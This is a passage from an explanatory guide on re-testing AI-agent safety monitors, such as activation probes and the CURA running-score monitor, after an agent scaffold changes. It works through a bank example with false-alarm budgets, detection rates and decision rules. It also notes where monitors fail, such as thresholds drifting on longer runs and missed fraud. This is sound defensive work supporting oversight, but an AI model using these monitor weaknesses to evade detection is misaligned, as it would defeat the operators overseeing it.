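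Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's input, so in principle they contain no information that an ideal monitor couldn't work out from the complete input. In practice they can still help, and in Gao's refusal test the gain from adding them held up on requests that weren't in the training data. With false alarms limited to 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in detection on those requests was 5 to 12 percentage points. Activations added nothing in the AgentDojo test.

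If the two monitors do equally well, speed may still be a reason to choose the one that reads activations. Gao found that saving one layer's activations had no measurable effect on speed for single requests and slowed batches of eight by less than 0.1%. The bank could then keep the probe as a first filter.

### Keep, re-threshold, refit or withdraw

The decision rule below applies the pass marks fixed at the start.

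| Result in the new scaffold | Decision |
|---|---|
| The old threshold meets both pass marks | Keep the monitor |
| The old probe meets them only with a new threshold | Re-threshold |
| Only a repaired or retrained probe meets them, on runs not used to build it | Refit |
| No probe meets them, or there are too few runs to tell | Withdraw |

A withdrawn monitor shouldn't block anything or serve as evidence that a run is safe. It can still help staff choose which cases to review first if it ranks them better than chance.

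Duan also ranked repairs by effort, putting label-free realignment first, score adjustments second and retraining last. After a scaffold change, it makes sense to try a new threshold before realignment, because the bank must include the honest runs for step 5 anyway.

A company with many monitors may not be able to re-test all of them at once. Duan trained a model to predict which monitors would lose the most AUROC after a model update. Re-testing the 30% of cases it ranked highest found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. The same approach might work for scaffold changes, but there is no comparable dataset to train it on.

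### A worked example

Suppose the bank's new scaffold takes 20 steps per payment. The bank decides in advance that it must be 95% confident that the monitor flags at most 5% of honest runs, and that the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's detection rate must lie above 65%.

If steps were independent, the budget per step would be

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/20) = 0.0026, or 0.26%

This is about one-twentieth of the budget per run. Real steps aren't independent, so the bank instead sets the threshold from the highest score in each run.

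The bank collects 100 honest runs. The lowest threshold it can use, by the method in the section on fixed thresholds, is the second-highest of the 100 scores. One run scores above that threshold, so the bank can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most 4.66%. By the same standard, the bank can keep the old threshold only if it flags no more than one of the 100 runs.

This test is strict. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 2%, well within the budget, would fail about 60% of the time by flagging two or more of the 100 runs. That is acceptable because the bank responds to a failure only by setting a new threshold. For example, if the old threshold flags nine runs, the bank replaces it with the second-highest score, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 2% on average.

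Next, the bank needs enough fraudulent runs to estimate the detection rate. If the true rate is around 80%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62 runs

An estimate to within 5 points would take 246. These have to be separate fraud attempts.

- If the new threshold catches 50 of the 62 frauds, the detection rate is 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 89%. The monitor passes, and the decision is to re-threshold.
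- If it catches only 36, the rate is 58% and the interval is 46% to 70%, so the monitor fails. The bank then tries a repair or a new probe and tests it on other fraud attempts.

A real monitor may fall well short of 80%. *CURA* (2026) describes one for computer-use agents that combines several signals into a score S at each step and keeps a running total:

W ← max(0, W + S − k)

Here k is a fixed amount that the monitor subtracts at each step, so W rises only when the score is above k. With k = 0.5, scores of 1, 2, −1 and 3 give totals of 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3. The monitor raises an alarm when W passes a threshold, which CURA sets for whole runs instead of single steps.

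| False-alarm budget | False alarms | Detections | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 61% | 19 steps |

The false-alarm rates come from the same successful runs that set the thresholds, so they don't show how the thresholds would perform on new runs. The warning time is probably longest at the strictest threshold because the monitor then catches only runs that go wrong early. If a new scaffold doubled the number of steps, W would have more steps to build up over, and the bank would need a new threshold even if the scores at each step looked the same.

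The bank first runs the monitor with the new threshold on real payments without letting it block any, and staff review the alarms it records. Real customers and memories may differ from those in the test runs, and in Gao's AgentDojo test, a change of user tasks may have been enough to push false alarms over the budget.

The bank should expect about four alarms in 200 honest payments. If it gets 16 or more, it should stop and find out how the real payments differ from its test runs, because a true alarm rate of 5% would produce that many only about 4% of the time.

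Silent running reveals little about missed fraud, because real fraud is rare and nobody reviews payments that don't trigger an alarm. The bank can stage fraud attempts during the silent period to test detection under realistic conditions. Meanwhile, it needs other protection, such as keeping large payments on the old scaffold, where the monitor still works.
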